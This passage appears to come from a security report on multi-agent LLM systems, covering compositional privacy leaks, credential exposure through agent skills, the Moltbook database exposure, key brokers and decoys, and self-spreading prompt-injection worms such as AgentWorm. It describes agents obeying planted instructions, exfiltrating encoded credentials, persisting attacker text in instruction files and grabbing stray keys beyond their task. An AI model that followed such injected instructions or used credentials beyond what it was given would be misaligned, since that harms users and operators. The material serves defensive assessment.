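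If the three details are independent and people are evenly spread, the answers together leave 3,000 × 1/20 × 1/10 × 1/15 = 1 person. Any two of the answers would leave only 10 to 20 people.

Real staff lists are less tidy. If employees fall at random into the 3,000 possible combinations of department, city and year, each employee has about a 37% chance of being the only person in their combination and about the same chance of sharing it with exactly one other. So in nearly three cases out of four, the questioner ends up with one or two names. Details that go together reveal less. If the whole department works in that one city, knowing the city adds nothing and about 10 candidates remain.

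Lahjouji and Colaco distinguish two ways an agent system can leak such facts. In inference, someone can deduce something they haven't seen from a single response. In compositional leakage, the facts are revealed only when two or more responses are combined, whether they come from one agent or several. Compositional leakage is harder for a local check to catch because each response is acceptable on its own.

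### An experiment with defenders who each hold one piece

Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025), in *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, measured how often this happens and what prevents it. They gave several defending agents one harmless table each and let an attacking agent question them in turn. In one example, the tables link customers to names, customers to purchases, and products to health conditions through insurance claims. When joined, the tables suggest that John, who has no diagnosed heart condition, is checking himself for one.

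The 119 scenarios included sensitive conclusions, which the defenders should have prevented, and harmless ones, which they should have allowed. The researchers compared six defences:

- Plain reasoning: the defender thinks step by step about its own data.
- Known combinations: it also has a list of fragments that are sensitive together.
- Question history: it has the list and a record of earlier questions.
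- Theory of mind: it has both, and estimates what the questioner knows and wants.
- Self-voting: it has both, judges the question several times and refuses if any vote is to refuse.
- Collaboration: the defenders pool their histories and vote, and one objection blocks the answer.

The first figure in each cell is the percentage of sensitive cases in which the attacker failed. The second is the percentage of harmless cases in which the questioner got the right answer.

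| Defence | Qwen3-32B | Gemini-2.5-pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reasoning | 31.1 / 68.9 | 34.1 / 65.9 | 70.5 / 63.6 |
| Known combinations | 35.8 / 76.4 | 33.7 / 67.3 | 75.9 / 64.4 |
| Question history | 29.8 / 64.4 | 39.1 / 73.9 | 92.1 / 64.0 |
| Theory of mind | 88.8 / 57.1 | 96.6 / 52.9 | 94.2 / 61.6 |
| Self-voting | 97.1 / 57.4 | 92.7 / 61.0 | 81.1 / 65.6 |
| Collaboration | 86.5 / 70.2 | 89.9 / 69.7 | 88.0 / 66.3 |

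With plain reasoning, Qwen3-32B let the attacker succeed in 68.9% of sensitive cases and gave useful answers in 68.9% of harmless ones. A defender that refused questions at random could have matched both rates, and Gemini-2.5-pro did no better than Qwen3-32B.

A record of earlier questions helped GPT-5 a great deal but hardly helped the other two models. An operator who adds such a record can't assume that the model will use it.

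Theory of mind prevented most leaks, but compared with plain reasoning, it reduced useful answers by about 12 points with Qwen3-32B, 13 with Gemini-2.5-pro and only 2 with GPT-5. Collaboration prevented nearly as many leaks without reducing usefulness by this measure. Patil and colleagues conclude that collaboration gives the best balance overall, though by their own average of the two percentages it came first only with Gemini-2.5-pro, and the leading methods were close on all three models. When they required a defender to get both halves of a matched pair right, the highest score in the experiment was 61.8%.

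These figures don't estimate how often such leaks happen in practice. The tables were synthetic, and the researchers gave the attacker a correct plan for which agents to ask and what to ask for, to approximate the worst case. A real attacker would have to work that out. On the other hand, every defence except plain reasoning started with a list of the dangerous combinations, which a real operator would have to write. The attacker also asked under one name, so the histories were complete. Collaboration adds a risk that the percentages don't measure, because the pooled record contains the answers already given and so becomes another place where the fragments are stored together.

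### The same leak without an attacker

An agent can also combine information itself while helping its user. In an example from *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a user asks an assistant to prepare a weekly expense report. The assistant finds a restaurant charge, a matching lunch in the calendar, a contact card showing that the guest recruits for a competitor, and a web search about whether non-compete clauses are valid. It infers that the user may be looking for another job and says so in the report, which goes to the user's manager.

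The researchers built 1,000 test cases of this kind. In each one, a sensitive conclusion is supported by two or more tool results combined, but not by any single result. Six models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3.5-Flash, completed the task in 98.0% of cases on average and disclosed the sensitive conclusion in 88.6%.

Nobody had planted an instruction, so removing untrusted input would not have prevented any of this. Access control could not have helped much either, because each result that contained a fragment also contained something the task required. Qiao and colleagues score models from 0 to 100 on how well they both complete the task and keep the secret. Three kinds of prompt warning raised the average score of 20.4 by only about 3.4 points. Training a model on examples of acceptable reports raised its score by 16.2 points on a separate set of cases.

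The 88.6% applies to cases the researchers built around a leak, and they say it doesn't show how often real deployments leak in this way. It does show that a model's skill at a task is poor evidence that it will avoid disclosing sensitive conclusions. An assessor can run a similar test on a deployed agent by listing a few conclusions its users would not want disclosed, checking which tools together provide enough information to reach them, and reading what the agent writes when it uses those tools for an ordinary task.

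### Why limits on each agent don't limit the pipeline

*Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Asif and Amiri, 2026) examines whether an operator can set a limit on what each agent may reveal and conclude that the whole system respects it. The paper considers a pipeline, in which each agent passes its output to the next.

They measure leakage as the mutual information I(O; S), the amount by which seeing an output O reduces uncertainty about a secret S. It is zero if the output reveals nothing about the secret, and one bit if the output fully reveals a yes-or-no secret whose two answers were equally likely.

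Agent i has its own secret S_i and produces the output O_i from the previous agent's output, some public input, and S_i. The operator limits how much each agent's output can reveal about its own secret, so that I(O_i; S_i) ≤ ε_i. An outsider sees only the last output, O_N, and the question is how much it reveals about all the secrets together.

The result depends on two assumptions. The secrets are independent, so that knowing one gives no information about another. And an earlier agent's secret can influence later outputs only through the messages passed along the pipeline, which mathematicians call a Markov condition. Asif and Amiri then prove that the total leakage is at most

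2^(N−1) ε_1 + 2^(N−2) ε_2 + … + ε_N.

For five agents with a limit of 0.1 bits each, that comes to 3.1 bits, or 31 times the limit on any one agent.

This is an upper bound, and it doesn't show that a pipeline ever leaks that much. The steps of the proof also give a tighter one. The last output can reveal at most ε_N about the last agent's own secret. Anything it reveals about earlier secrets must have come through the previous agent's message, and processing a message cannot add information about secrets that the agent has no other access to. Applying the same reasoning to each earlier agent gives a total of at most ε_1 + ε_2 + … + ε_N, or 0.5 bits in the example. The doubling at each step therefore comes from how the authors bound the terms, as does their conclusion that leaks by early agents matter exponentially more. They say their experiments also support protecting the early agents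 most.

A pipeline's total leak can equal the sum of its agents' individual leaks. If each of five agents reveals 0.1 bits about its own secret and forwards everything it received, the last output reveals 0.5 bits. So a milder version of the practical conclusion still holds. An operator who wants to keep the whole pipeline under 0.5 bits has to divide that allowance among the five agents instead of giving each one 0.5.

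Their experiments fit this only loosely. On medical questions, with pipelines built from one LLaMA model, the average leak per agent rose from 0.49 with two agents to 1.05 with five. Asif and Amiri present this as the amplification their theorem predicts, but the figure averages how much each agent reveals about its own secret and doesn't directly measure how much the final output reveals about all the secrets. Training the agents to reveal less brought the five-agent average down to 0.14, while success on harmless questions fell from 87% to 81%.

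If the assumptions fail, even the plain sum gives no protection. Suppose two agents each hold a secret yes-or-no answer with even odds. The first sends nothing, so it leaks zero. The second reads the first one's answer from a shared memory and reports only whether the two answers match. By itself, the report gives no information about either answer, so the second agent also leaks zero by the per-agent measure. But the report reveals one bit about the pair, and anyone who already knows one answer can now work out the other. The shared memory lets this happen while both agents stay within a limit of zero.

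### How the mapping goes wrong

Shared memory is also easy to miss on an access map, because designers draw the messages that agents are supposed to exchange and leave out the places where agents can pass information unintentionally. For example, agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate could all write to and read from its package store. To find such places, the assessor can ignore the design diagram, list everything each agent has permission to write to or read, and draw an arrow from one agent to another wherever the first can write to something the second can read.

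Long-term memory can also carry untrusted input from one session to the next. Meta treats a new session with an empty context window as a fresh start, but if the agent saves a stranger's text to memory on Monday and recalls it on Tuesday, the assessor should mark Tuesday's session as exposed to untrusted input.

*From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) considers two agents that share a file. The first agent reads sensitive or outside material and writes the file, and the second reads it and then tries to send data out or run a program. The proposed system labels the file and refuses the second agent's action unless an authorised process has removed the sensitive content. The guarantee covers only the files, tools and processes that the enforcing software controls, so somebody still has to find the channels that the software doesn't control.

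Passing a published test does not replace the map. *Judging Before Propagation* (2026) lists recent benchmarks that test for leaks in shared memory and in messages between agents, which older tests ignored. But Lahjouji and Colaco found none that tests an agent across databases, documents, tools, memory and messages under one privacy policy. An agent can pass a separate test for each of these and still read a value from a database, save it to memory and later forward it to another agent.

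Maps also go out of date. If someone gives B in the three-agent example a web search tool a month after the review, B will have untrusted input, sensitive data and an outlet without inheriting anything. *ACaM* and *AgentFlow* propose generating the inventory from program code, which makes it easy to repeat the search after every code change. This method misses changes made outside the code, such as a wider permission on a database account or a connector that an employee installs. Willison worries most about users who mix tools from different suppliers in this way, because no supplier can see the combination. The operator therefore needs to repeat the search whenever a tool, permission or shared store changes.

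A map can also flag too many outlets to be useful. Marks spread along every arrow, so in a closely connected system nearly every agent is marked as both untrusted and sensitive, and every outlet fails the check. If the operator blocks them all, the agents can't do their work. If a person has to approve every message, they soon start approving them without checking. Meta acknowledges that human approval doesn't suit some useful agents, such as those that run in the background.

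The operator can solve this by specifying the points where a mark may be removed. A's fixed list of categories is one such point, because a stranger's instruction cannot pass through it. A process that removes customer details from B's summaries is another, provided it really does remove them. An ordinary summary written by a model doesn't qualify, since it can carry over both the planted instruction and the private detail. Each exception becomes part of the system's defences, so the operator has to test it like any other control and reconsider it when the agents on either side change.

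## Finding exposed credentials and keeping them from agents

An access map lists the credentials each agent is supposed to hold. Agents also come across other credentials, such as a key someone pasted into a chat or a token a tool printed while it ran, and each can open an access route that is missing from the map. The operator has to find these credentials first, and can then set up the system so that agents can use a service without holding its key.

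### One key, five stages

*API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) divides credential exposure into five stages: introduction, propagation, trigger, execution and persistence. The researchers' employer, Corvic AI, makes a credential vault, but the stages apply to any agent system.

An employee of the imaginary shop might paste the payment service's key into a chat with the support agent to get a stuck refund through. Prompt templates, source files and tool settings can also introduce keys. Many agent frameworks make this likely because they guide developers to keep keys in unencrypted environment variables, according to *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026). A scanner can check chat messages and files for key-like strings before they reach the model. It works best when a provider starts all its keys with the same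 few characters, and it tends to miss encoded keys and passwords that look like ordinary words.

The key starts to spread as soon as the harness copies the message into the context window. It may then appear in the saved conversation, the logs, the agent's memory, code the agent writes and error messages. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026) describes test tasks in which an agent has a good reason to contact an outside service but attaches a configuration file containing credentials. The service receives the credentials, and the local log of tool calls keeps a second copy. The operator can scan its own logs and memory if it knows where they all are, but it can't scan the outside service's copy.

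A trigger is whatever leads the agent to disclose or misuse the key, such as a planted instruction, a malicious tool result, an ordinary model error or a prompt from the user. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal exercise in which a researcher tricked an employee into giving a coding agent a prompt that looked like routine setup work. The prompt included an instruction to read the employee's cloud credentials, encode them and send them to an outside address. The agent did so in 24 of 25 runs. A filter that searched outgoing traffic for the original key would have missed the encoded version.

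At the execution stage, someone uses the key, and there is no longer an exposed secret to scan for. The service's access log shows a request with a valid key. A reviewer might notice an unusual address or request volume, but a thief who behaves like the agent leaves few signs.

Persistence means that the key keeps working elsewhere until it expires or someone revokes it. The operator can search public code for its own keys. GitGuardian, which sells secret detection, counted about 23.8 million hard-coded secrets in public GitHub commits in 2024, though Kenney and colleagues caution that detecting a secret doesn't show that it still worked. Scanners also can't find copies on a thief's own machine.

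Of these stages, a designer can remove the first two. If no reusable key enters the model's context or the agent's environment, most of the later copies are never made.

### What agent skills leak

A skill is an installable add-on that gives an agent instructions and code for a task. Many skills run on the user's machine with all the access of the program that started them, so they can read keys unrelated to their purpose. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a random sample of 17,022 skills from a snapshot of 170,226 on the marketplace SkillsMP.

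The researchers first searched the skills' code and written instructions for signs of credential handling, which left 3,156 candidates. They then ran each candidate in an isolated environment containing fake keys, each marked so that a leak could be traced to one skill. Every candidate ran three times on an ordinary task and three times on content with a planted instruction. Three reviewers read the 1,427 skills that behaved suspiciously and compared what each one did with what its description promised.

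They confirmed leaks in 520 skills, or 3.1% of the sample, with 1,708 separate issues. They judged 83 of the skills malicious and put the other 437 down to negligence. The negligent ones leaked in four ways, and some leaked in more than one:

| How the credential leaks | Issues | Skills |
|---|---|---|
| The skill prints it, for example in debugging output | 1,007 | 352 |
| The developer wrote it into code, documentation or settings | 249 | 107 |
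| The skill passes it insecurely, for example as a command-line argument | 110 | 77 |
| It remains in a temporary file, command history or similar | 5 | 5 |

Developers often print a value to check that their program works. This does little harm on a developer's own screen, but an agent's harness captures the printed output and puts it into the context window, where a later question or a planted instruction can lead the agent to reveal it. One skill for Google's office software printed two login tokens this way.

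The malicious skills accounted for the remaining 337 issues. More than half of these gave an outsider control of the machine, and many of the others disguised what the code did.

Chen and colleagues report that 76.3% of the affected skills (397 of 520) leaked credentials through the combination of instructions and code, 20.6% through code alone and 3.1% through text alone. One malicious skill was described as a weather forecast tool, but its code read the user's credential file and sent it to an attacker. A detector that reads only the text would find an ordinary weather tool, and one that reads only the code would find a program that reads a credential and sends it somewhere, as legitimate skills do when they log in to a service. Of the 1,427 skills the reviewers read, 907 were harmless because they sent credentials only to destinations that their descriptions disclosed and their tasks required.

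The paper also says that these 397 cases "can only be detected" by analysing both parts together, but its own method contradicts this. The researchers first searched code and text separately, and only 111 of the 3,156 candidates matched both searches, so at least 286 of the 397 must have matched only one. They did have to read both parts to tell a leak from legitimate use. An operator can still start with an ordinary secret scanner, as long as somebody checks each hit against what the skill is supposed to do.

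The true share of leaking skills may be higher than 3.1%. The first search discarded 8,343 skills that contained none of its keywords, and the code analysis stopped tracking a key once the program copied it to another variable. However, 237 of the 437 negligent skills leaked in at most one of their three ordinary runs and counted as vulnerable only with the planted instruction. All the skills came from one marketplace.

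SkillsMP removed the malicious skills, and developers fixed 91.6% of the hard-coded cases. But other people had already copied the projects, and the deleted credentials remained in more than 50 of the copies. Deleting a key from a file does not stop the key from working, so the developer also has to revoke it.

### Moltbook

Moltbook is a social network where AI agents post, comment and send private messages. Its founder has said that he left all the coding to AI. On 31 January 2026, the security company Wiz told him that anyone could read and change the site's whole database.

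Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports finding a database key in the code that Moltbook sends to every visitor's browser. Supabase, which supplied the database, designs such keys to be public, provided the site's owner sets rules about which rows each visitor may read or change. Moltbook had no such rules. A secret scanner would have been little help, because it would either have flagged a key that is meant to be public or ignored it for that reason. The missing rules became apparent only when someone tested what the key could access.

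Moltbook's database contained about 1.5 million tokens, each giving full control of one agent's account. It also held about 35,000 email addresses by Wiz's count (Infosecurity Magazine's *Vibe-Coded Moltbook Exposes User Data, API Keys and More* gives 30,000) and 4,060 private conversations between agents. Some of these conversations included keys for unrelated services, such as OpenAI's. Moltbook could not revoke those keys, even if it closed its database, because other companies had issued them. About 17,000 people owned all the agents, so the number of people affected was much smaller than the number of tokens.

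Moltbook's first fix stopped outsiders from reading the most sensitive tables, but they could still change public posts, which Wiz confirmed by editing a live one. Moltbook then blocked such edits, and it secured the last exposed tables a little over three hours after Wiz first contacted it.

The write access matters most here because agents read the posts. An attacker with read access alone could have copied the tokens and impersonated any agent on Moltbook, but write access would also have let them add an instruction to an existing popular post, under the name of an agent that others followed. Any agent that read the post might have followed the instruction using whatever access its owner had given it, perhaps to a mailbox or a code repository. One missing setting therefore exposed credentials on Moltbook and gave an attacker a way to cause agents to misuse credentials elsewhere. Wiz did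 not test whether agents would obey a planted post, so nobody knows how far such an attack would have spread.

### Narrower scope and shorter lifetimes

An operator can compare ways of managing credentials by multiplying the number of exposed keys by the number of services each one opens and the hours it stays valid. Suppose the imaginary shop's agents can read 12 keys, each of which opens five services and lasts 90 days, or 2,160 hours. The total exposure is 12 × 5 × 2,160 = 129,600 service-hours.

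| Arrangement | Keys | Services per key | Hours valid | Service-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 12 | 5 | 2,160 | 129,600 |
| One service per key | 12 | 1 | 2,160 | 25,920 |
| One-hour keys | 12 | 5 | 1 | 60 |
| Both changes | 12 | 1 | 1 | 12 |

Shortening the lifetime reduces the total far more because 2,160 can be cut by a much larger factor than 5. These figures assume that a thief takes every key as soon as the shop issues it and that nobody notices. If staff discovered the theft after three days and revoked the long-lived keys, the first row would be 12 × 5 × 72 = 4,320 service-hours, still 72 times the figure for one-hour keys.

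A service-hour is a crude unit because an hour in the payment system can be much more damaging than a month in the delivery tracker. The shop should therefore also do the calculation for its most dangerous services alone. Software can also do a lot in an hour. At Hugging Face, stolen production credentials reached the agents' message board within 26 minutes.

The hours column has to include anything that can renew the key. Many services issue a short-lived access token with a longer-lived refresh token that can obtain new access tokens. The Google skill in Chen and colleagues' study printed both, so the access token's short life would have given no protection. Short lifetimes also do little against an attacker who still controls the agent, because the system keeps giving that agent new keys.

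Narrowly scoped tokens limit what such an attacker can do. But Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* argues that narrow scope is not a sufficient defence for tokens that an agent can read, because it relies on an assumption about what a model cannot do with a limited token, and models keep getting more capable. Anthropic instead put the tokens where the agent's code cannot reach them.

### Letting a broker use the key

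A vault stores credentials away from the agent, and a broker uses them on the agent's behalf. The shop's agent would ask for a payment through "the payment connection". The broker would check the request, add the key, forward the request to the payment service and return the answer. In Docker's version, the agent's isolated environment contains only a placeholder, and a program outside that environment replaces the placeholder with the real key in outgoing requests. *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a healthcare deployment that runs the broker in a separate container beside each agent. An audit there had found keys in start-up scripts, project folders and settings files that any user could read.

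Kenney and colleagues tested Corvic's own vault by running code from the agent's position and looking for the key. All 16 of their checks passed. None of the 20 environment variables held a credential, and none of 12 common places for storing credentials existed. Three outside services that repeat back whatever they receive returned no key. A call to GitHub succeeded even though the code making it contained no credential, and a call to an unrelated service failed because it had none.

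A second connection, to an economic data service, failed because the vault sent the key in a part of the request where the service doesn't check for it. No secret leaked, but GitHub is the only service that the test showed the vault logging in to successfully. Kenney and colleagues call their study small and say it certifies nothing. They did not test what happens when a service redirects a request to another address, or when an attacker controls the service.

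*CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) found a similar benefit in a test that asked agents to reveal a web service's key. Two systems that gave the agent the key leaked it every time, and the broker never did. For keys to remote machines, no system leaked anything, so that half of the test could not show an advantage. The broker added about 0.15 milliseconds to a web request, which is negligible compared with the time a model takes to answer.

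These tests are good evidence that a well-built broker stops an agent from revealing a key it would otherwise hold, but much weaker evidence that a broker prevents misuse. Jin and colleagues also tried to measure misuse by prompting agents to use their credentials on forbidden targets, but the misuse rate was zero both with and without the broker.

### Misuse without a stolen key

If a stranger's email persuades the shop's agent to refund the wrong account, the broker attaches the payment key as usual, and the agent doesn't need to see it. *Caging the Agents* acknowledges that someone who takes over an agent still gets access to the broker.

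Kenney and colleagues' own ratings show the same gap. They scored eight threats by likelihood and impact, each out of five, and multiplied the two. With the vault, the score for a secret pasted into a prompt fell from 25 to 4, but indirect prompt injection fell only from 25 to 12, and connections with too many privileges from 20 to 15. The exact numbers mean little because the raters were judging their employer's product. But a vendor has no obvious reason to understate what its vault achieves, so the two high remaining scores are more believable.

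An attacker may also supply their own credential. In a case that an outsider reported to Anthropic, a malicious file in a user's folder contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. The company's desktop agent, Claude Cowork, followed the instructions and uploaded the user's other files to that account. The network control allowed the connection because the product has to reach Anthropic's servers to work. Anthropic now rejects requests from that environment unless they carry the session's own token. The company also warns that when a poisoned tool result leads an agent to send data out, the log shows only a successful, authorised call.

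The broker therefore has to check the request as well as attach the key. CapSeal checks the destination, the type of request and the format of its contents. For the shop, a useful rule would compare the refund with the original order and allow payment only to the card the customer used. Kenney and colleagues also want a person to approve transfers, deletions and changes of privilege.

In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) use a broker that issues a new short-lived token whenever one agent hands work to another. The token covers only the sub-task and works only for the receiving agent. In 2,000 simulated cases, a compromised agent with a shared all-purpose credential could perform all 8,100 available actions. With the broker, it could perform 1.5 on average. The drop is this large because the researchers gave one agent access to everything and the other access only to its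 sub-task. The test does confirm that the software enforced the limit, and the broker rejected all 200,000 forged tokens.

Dantuluri and Sundi, who work for a company that sells a product based on the same principles, also say that the broker blocks confused deputy attacks. It can do so only when the misuse falls outside the agent's task. An agent with a token for paying refunds can still use it to pay the wrong person unless the token is limited to a specific account and amount. Operators can't assume their software sets such limits, since the researchers found none by default in LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, three widely used frameworks for building agents.

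### Decoy credentials

A decoy credential grants no access and raises an alarm when someone tries to use it. For years, defenders have planted fake accounts, files, records and passwords for this purpose (*PHANTOM*, 2026). The method assumes that legitimate users have no reason to touch a decoy.

Ghifiardi (2026), in *Optional Traps*, tested decoys on AI agents told to export records from a mock service. In a first trial, the service leaked a real key and the decoys sat elsewhere. The agent took the real key and never looked at a decoy. The main experiment then compared three versions of the service, with 20 sessions each:

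| Version of the service | Agent exported the records | Service cut the agent off |
|---|---|---|
| Leaks a real key | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Leak closed | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Leak replaced by a decoy key | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

Closing the leak prevented the theft. The decoy prevented nothing further, but it raised an alarm that identified the attacking agent. Ghifiardi used small models and one artificial service, and told the agents where to look, so a stronger agent in a real system might behave differently. The placement result is still useful. A decoy belongs where an intruder would expect to find a real key, and the real key has to be removed.

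Decoys can also miss a hijacked agent that already has the access it needs, for example through a broker, because it has no reason to try a stray key.

In a later trial, a legitimate agent set off the alarm. It had the correct key in its instructions, but it found the decoy, used that instead and lost its access. A person with a working login would rarely do this, but an agent may treat any key it finds as a helpful clue. Operators should treat the alarm as strong evidence of an attack, not proof. Ghifiardi's system cut off only the client that used the decoy, and only for 15 minutes.

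## Estimating how far one compromise can spread

A hijacked agent can still write to other agents even if it is denied access to keys. The number it compromises depends on what they read from it, which keys and files they share with it, and how alike the agents are. An operator can roughly estimate this number in advance and use it to decide which connections to cut first.

### Routes from one agent to the next

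Messages are the most direct route. A compromised agent sends a second agent an email, chat message or task containing the attacker's instruction. Agents often rewrite what they pass on, so the instruction can weaken along the way.

When agents share memory and files, a compromised agent only has to write an instruction once. Every agent that later opens the file reads it, even if someone has shut down the first agent. iTnews' *Microsoft can't kill dogged researcher's Copilot for Word worm* describes a demonstration by Håkon Måløy, a Norwegian data scientist, who hid instructions in a Word document. When Microsoft's Copilot assistant drafted a report from that document, it halved the report's financial figures and copied the hidden text into the new file. The new file could then infect others, even after the original was gone. Copilot could also find an infected file by itself while searching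 a user's online storage.

A malicious skill doesn't weaken as it spreads through a registry, because every agent that installs it gets the same text and code. A compromised agent can recommend the skill to its peers. If an attacker instead poisons an update to a skill that forty agents already use, the update can reach all forty without any agent recommending it.

When several agents' accounts use the same credential, a compromise can spread without the attacker having to persuade any more agents. Anyone who holds the credential can act as all of those agents, as Moltbook's exposed tokens would have allowed.

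### The reproduction number

Epidemiologists describe an outbreak by its reproduction number, R, which is the average number of new cases each case causes while nearly everyone is still healthy. An outbreak tends to grow if R is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. For agents that persuade one another,

R = agents contacted × chance that each reads the content × chance that it complies and passes it on.

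Suppose one of the imaginary shop's agents writes to 12 others, each has an 80% chance of reading the message, and 15% of those that read it comply and pass it on. Then R = 12 × 0.8 × 0.15 = 1.44, and the tenth round of infections would add about 38 agents per starting case, on average. But if each contact is an independent chance, about 42% of starting cases die out because the first few agents infect nobody.

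If the shop cuts compliance to 8%, R falls to 12 × 0.8 × 0.08 = 0.77. Each starting case then leads to an average of 1 + 0.77 + 0.77² + … = 1/(1 − 0.77) ≈ 4.3 compromised agents, including itself.

With 12 contacts, the break-even compliance rate is about 10.4%. Cutting the contacts from 12 to 8 would also bring the spread below break-even, since 8 × 0.8 × 0.15 = 0.96. Reducing contacts is often the better option, because the operator can count them on the access map and limit them in software, whereas compliance depends on how well the attacker writes.

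To estimate compliance, the operator can plant a harmless marked request in a test copy of the system and count how many agents repeat it. An agent that ignores the request but quotes the whole message in its reply has still passed the request on. If about 30 agents in a row fail to repeat it, the true rate for that wording is probably below 10.4%, though another wording may be repeated more often.

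### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats every agent as average, so its estimate of R is far too low when a few agents have most of the connections. Suppose 900 agents each exchange messages with 4 others, and 100 busy agents each exchange messages with 84. The average is still 12. But 70% of all connections lead to a busy agent, so the agent at the end of a randomly chosen connection has 60 connections on average, 59 of them to agents other than the sender. At 8% compliance, R is then 59 × 0.8 × 0.08 = 3.8 instead of 0.77. The operator should therefore start with the busy agents when limiting what agents may forward.

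Persistent memory has a similar effect. R counts every agent that a compromised agent infects before somebody cleans it up, so the number of contacts must cover that whole period. If the shop's agent reaches 12 new agents a week and the instruction stays in its memory for three weeks, it has 36 contacts, and R at 8% compliance is 2.3. Memory can also restart an outbreak that seemed to be over if an agent recalls a note it saved weeks earlier.

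The formula also assumes one attempt per contact, so it can underestimate spread when an agent meets the same instruction in several places. It can overestimate spread because growth slows once many of an agent's contacts are already compromised, and because people may notice odd messages and step in. R is therefore most useful for comparing two designs of the same system, and a value slightly below 1 gives little assurance that a compromise will die out.

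### AgentWorm

Researchers have built self-spreading attacks on language-model agents since Morris II in 2024, and *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) summarises the early ones. In Morris II, an email assistant retrieved an email containing a planted instruction, leaked data and forwarded the instruction to the next assistant. In Agent Smith, a single manipulated image spread through one-to-one chats in a simulation of up to a million agents. Prompt Infection passed instructions between agents in the same system.

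In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) attacked unmodified copies of OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own machines. More than 40,000 copies are active, but the researchers used only their own, on one isolated computer. OpenClaw loads a file of standing instructions at the start of each session and can edit that file itself. The researchers counted a full success when the target wrote the attacker's text into the file, carried out a harmful step after a restart, and passed the text on while answering a routine request.

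The experiment tested every combination of three routes, three harmful steps and five models 50 times, for a total of 2,250 trials. In each trial, the infected agent could make three attempts, each a conversation of up to eight turns. The attack fully succeeded in 63% of trials.

| Route | Success, all models | Lowest and highest model | Average hops, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link to a web page | 51% | 37%, 73% | 4.1 |
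| Recommended skill | 82% | 53%, 91% | 4.8 |
| Text in a message | 55% | 31%, 96% | 3.0 |

The last column comes from separate tests in which each newly infected agent tried to infect one more, with 30 chains per route. The researchers stopped at five hops, so the attack might have spread further through skills. It spread least through message text because each agent reworded it, and a coordinator's order became a colleague's suggestion.

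In all 90 further trials, the attacker's text was still in the file after five restarts. Making three attempts instead of one raised the attack's success rate against Kimi-K2.5, the most resistant model, from 22% to 40%. If the attempts were independent, the rate would have been 53%, so an agent that has refused once is somewhat more likely to refuse again.

These experiments measured only the last of the three factors in R. To project the spread among 40,000 agents, Zhang and colleagues assumed that each infected agent reaches five others per round and that all five are exposed to the attack. Even with Kimi-K2.5, an infected agent would then infect two others in the first round. If operators clean up 5% of infected agents per round, infection settles at 95% to 97% of the population, depending on the model. If they clean up half, it settles at 37% to 58%.

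Zhang and colleagues conclude that faster cleanup cannot prevent a widespread compromise. But they assume that the network is uniform and that nobody fixes the underlying weakness, so a cleaned agent is as easy to infect as before. Even in their own projection, the infection dies out if each agent reaches one other per round and operators clean up half of the infected agents. They also acknowledge that busy channels and watchful people would slow a real outbreak. However, using the attack's full success rate makes their estimate too low, because an agent that refuses the harmful step can still pass the text on. Kimi-K2.5 passed it on in 55% of trials, while the attack fully succeeded in 40%.

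### A worm that crossed between frameworks

In *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, Zha and Wang (2026) tested three open-source agent frameworks, which they keep anonymous while the developers work on fixes. They analysed the source code and found 31 places where an agent can save text that later returns to its context window. The most dangerous were files that an agent rereads on a schedule to check whether it has work to do. Once the attacker's text is in such a file, the agent reads it at the next check and may post it to a shared channel, where other agents find it.

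The attack infected three agents in a row, both within each framework and in a chain that crossed from one framework to another, with no human action after the first message. Zha and Wang report that both models they tested, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash, complied 100% of the time, but they give no number of trials, and both are small, older models. The result shows that a worm can cross between frameworks, but not how often it would.

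Zha and Wang did not have to adapt their attack to each framework, but Zhang and colleagues had to rewrite their worm for Hermes Agent, a separately developed framework that scans skills before installing them and loads their full text only on demand. The rewritten worm still succeeded in 57% of 60 trials, compared with 91% for the skill route on OpenClaw with the same model.

### What reduced the spread, and at what cost

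Both studies tested defences, though neither measured the cost in lost work.

| Defence | Study | Effect | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strictest written warning in the agent's settings | Zhang and colleagues | Full success fell from 65% to 37% | Little effort; effect on ordinary work not measured |
| Blocking most or all shell commands | Zhang and colleagues | Harmful step fell to 0%; passing on fell only from 76% to 70% | Agent loses those commands |
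| Sandbox that discards file changes | Zhang and colleagues | All stages fell to 0% | Agent cannot keep changes to its own files |
| No file writing | Zha and Wang | Attack spread but did not persist | Agent cannot save work |
| No messaging | Zha and Wang | Attack persisted but did not spread | Agent cannot write to anyone |
| Control on rereading tainted files | Zha and Wang | Blocked every attack they had demonstrated | Delay not reported |

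A written warning takes little effort to add but is weak. With five contacts who all read the message, even the strictest warning lowers R only from 3.25 to 1.85. Blocking commands can mislead an operator, because the harm stops while the infection keeps spreading. Approving commands by hand takes time, and Zhang and colleagues cite an OpenClaw user who spent 20 to 30 minutes a day on it before relaxing the setting.

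The sandbox, an isolated environment whose contents are deleted after the session, had the best result. But Zhang and colleagues tested whether an agent passed the text on in a new session, after the sandbox had discarded it. Zha and Wang found that an agent unable to write files could still pass an instruction on. A sandbox therefore prevents lasting infection, but an agent may still forward a bad message immediately after reading it, and stopping that requires limiting what the agent sends.

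Zha and Wang's defence covers both cases. It tracks which files contain text that an outsider may have influenced, and it doesn't load those files while the agent can take risky actions. If the agent has to read outside text directly, the defence blocks it from taking risky actions afterwards. They prove that no attack can get from a saved file back into the agent and cause a risky action, provided the defence checks every read and treats everything the agent writes after reading outside text as suspect.

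They say ordinary work continued, but they don't report how many legitimate actions the software blocked. They count sending messages to outside systems as risky, so the rule, applied strictly, would stop the shop's support agent from answering the email it had just read.

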